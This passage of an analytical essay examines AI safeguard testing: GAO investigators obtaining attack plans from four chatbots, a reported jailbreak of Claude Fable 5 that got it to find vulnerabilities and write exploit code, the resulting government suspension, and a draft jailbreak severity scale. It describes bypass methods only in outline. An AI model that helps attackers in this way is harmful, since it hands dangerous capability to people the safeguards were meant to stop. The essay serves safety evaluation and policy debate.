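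Walsh described a similar review by one of the companies, covering more than 300 prompts. About a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop quotes him as saying that this mix of replies was "almost showing off their safeguards". But he added that the safeguards hadn't worked in this case, because the investigators still got the information they wanted. He is right, but the refusals may have made the investigators spend more time, and a less patient attacker might have stopped.

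The tests also can't show which chatbot is safest. GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which, and tested each one once, in one of two scenarios. A chatbot that helped with one scenario might have resisted the other. Anthropic objected to comparing the models, according to FedScoop, and a ranking based on these tests would have had little value.

It is harder to say how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do. GAO says they assembled existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that time could matter a great deal to someone with little expertise. But all four tests used a chatbot, so none measured how long the same people would have taken with a search engine. A controlled trial could give two similar groups the same planning task, let only one use a chatbot, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote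 them.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. This is plausible because months had passed, but confirming it would take a new test. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but rerunning the old prompts would only check for the same failures.

Monitoring also had unclear results. One company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. Brinsa writes that GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. In a real case, the attacker could have copied the plan by then, although a suspension might still stop him from getting further help.

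### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared an underlying model that Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

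Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

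Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing the models. In its statement on the day of the order, it described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In this first statement, Anthropic didn't mention the code demonstrating an exploit, which appeared in the later account.

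Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Many also found the flaws, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the reported outputs gave an attacker nothing that wasn't available elsewhere.

This comparison is the right one for judging how harmful those outputs were, but it is less conclusive about the technique, since a method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find harder ones. The government had some reason to worry about that possibility, because outsiders had bypassed the public model's safeguards within days of its release, and those safeguards were what separated it from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use.

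Anthropic answered that the technique hadn't reached the dangerous abilities. It deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: a minor one only gets into this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. It classed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable as minor.

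Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, and FAR.AI's leaderboard tests didn't find one in July either. These results are far stronger evidence than 300 failed messages, because skilled people were looking for weaknesses and could adapt. Like any pass, they still can't rule out a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

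Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading company could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This is a good argument against a rule that counts any successful attack as disqualifying. But one success could justify withdrawal if it unlocked something dangerous enough. A government that sees a new bypass has to act before anyone knows how far it extends, and waiting could be harmful if the bypass is serious. Suspending a widely used product also does harm, and Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

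The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure measures how well the repair works on a known attack, not on new ones. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

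The outcome doesn't settle whether the suspension was justified. The government may have concluded that the original risk was small, that the new classifier had reduced it enough, or both.

A report of one bypass also can't give a failure rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from the same month, was designed to measure that rate. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had every apparent success independently judged again. Such a study can estimate how often these attacks work, but a low average wouldn't rule out a different technique that works every time.

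Even a claim that a model can fail needs evidence that the failure happened. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny separately claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public. It can be easy to mistake which model produced an answer. Since Fable's return, for example, its service has passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a reply in a Fable conversation may come from a different model. A useful report of a jailbreak therefore includes the complete conversation and a record of which model produced each answer.

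### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Software companies have a common scale for rating security flaws, called CVSS, but there was no equivalent for jailbreaks when the US government had to decide what to do about Fable. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass. The draft covers cybersecurity and rates each jailbreak on four criteria:

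| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond what existing tools and other models can do. |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many different tasks or targets. |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique needs little effort or skill to turn it into a working attack. |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or easy to find. |

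("Discoverability" here means how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, whereas Freenor and colleagues use the word for how often an attack succeeds.)

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't quickly fix the weakness.

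IT Brief New Zealand describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, the outputs in the Amazon report would also score zero for capability gain, because weaker models could produce all of them. The government might have disputed that score, but the two sides would at least have known to argue about the comparison with weaker models.

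The scale improves on a plain count of successful attacks because it separates how much a jailbreak unlocks from how easily people can use it. But because the scores are added, a weak trick that everyone knows could get the same total as a powerful one that only a few specialists can find. Letting reviewers raise a level helps, but it also makes the result depend more on their judgement. Anthropic has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its own models, so outside reviewers would make the ratings more credible.

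A jailbreak's rating can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers a large advantage. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one jailbreak adds, but reviewers who use it can miss a growing danger across the industry. Suppose five companies' models can all help with the same attack once jailbroken. If reviewers compare each model with the other four, they will score every jailbreak's capability gain as zero, even though attackers can do much more than they could before any of the models existed. A regulator would also need to compare the models with what people could do without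 AI.

GAO's results would be hard to rate even if the scale covered plans for physical attacks. Discoverability would be high, because the investigators used common techniques and needed less than 12 hours per chatbot. Breadth is unknown, because they tested each chatbot on only one scenario. The capability gain would depend on whether reviewers compared the content of the plans with what was already public, or the time needed to produce them with the weeks or months a person might have needed to assemble the same information.
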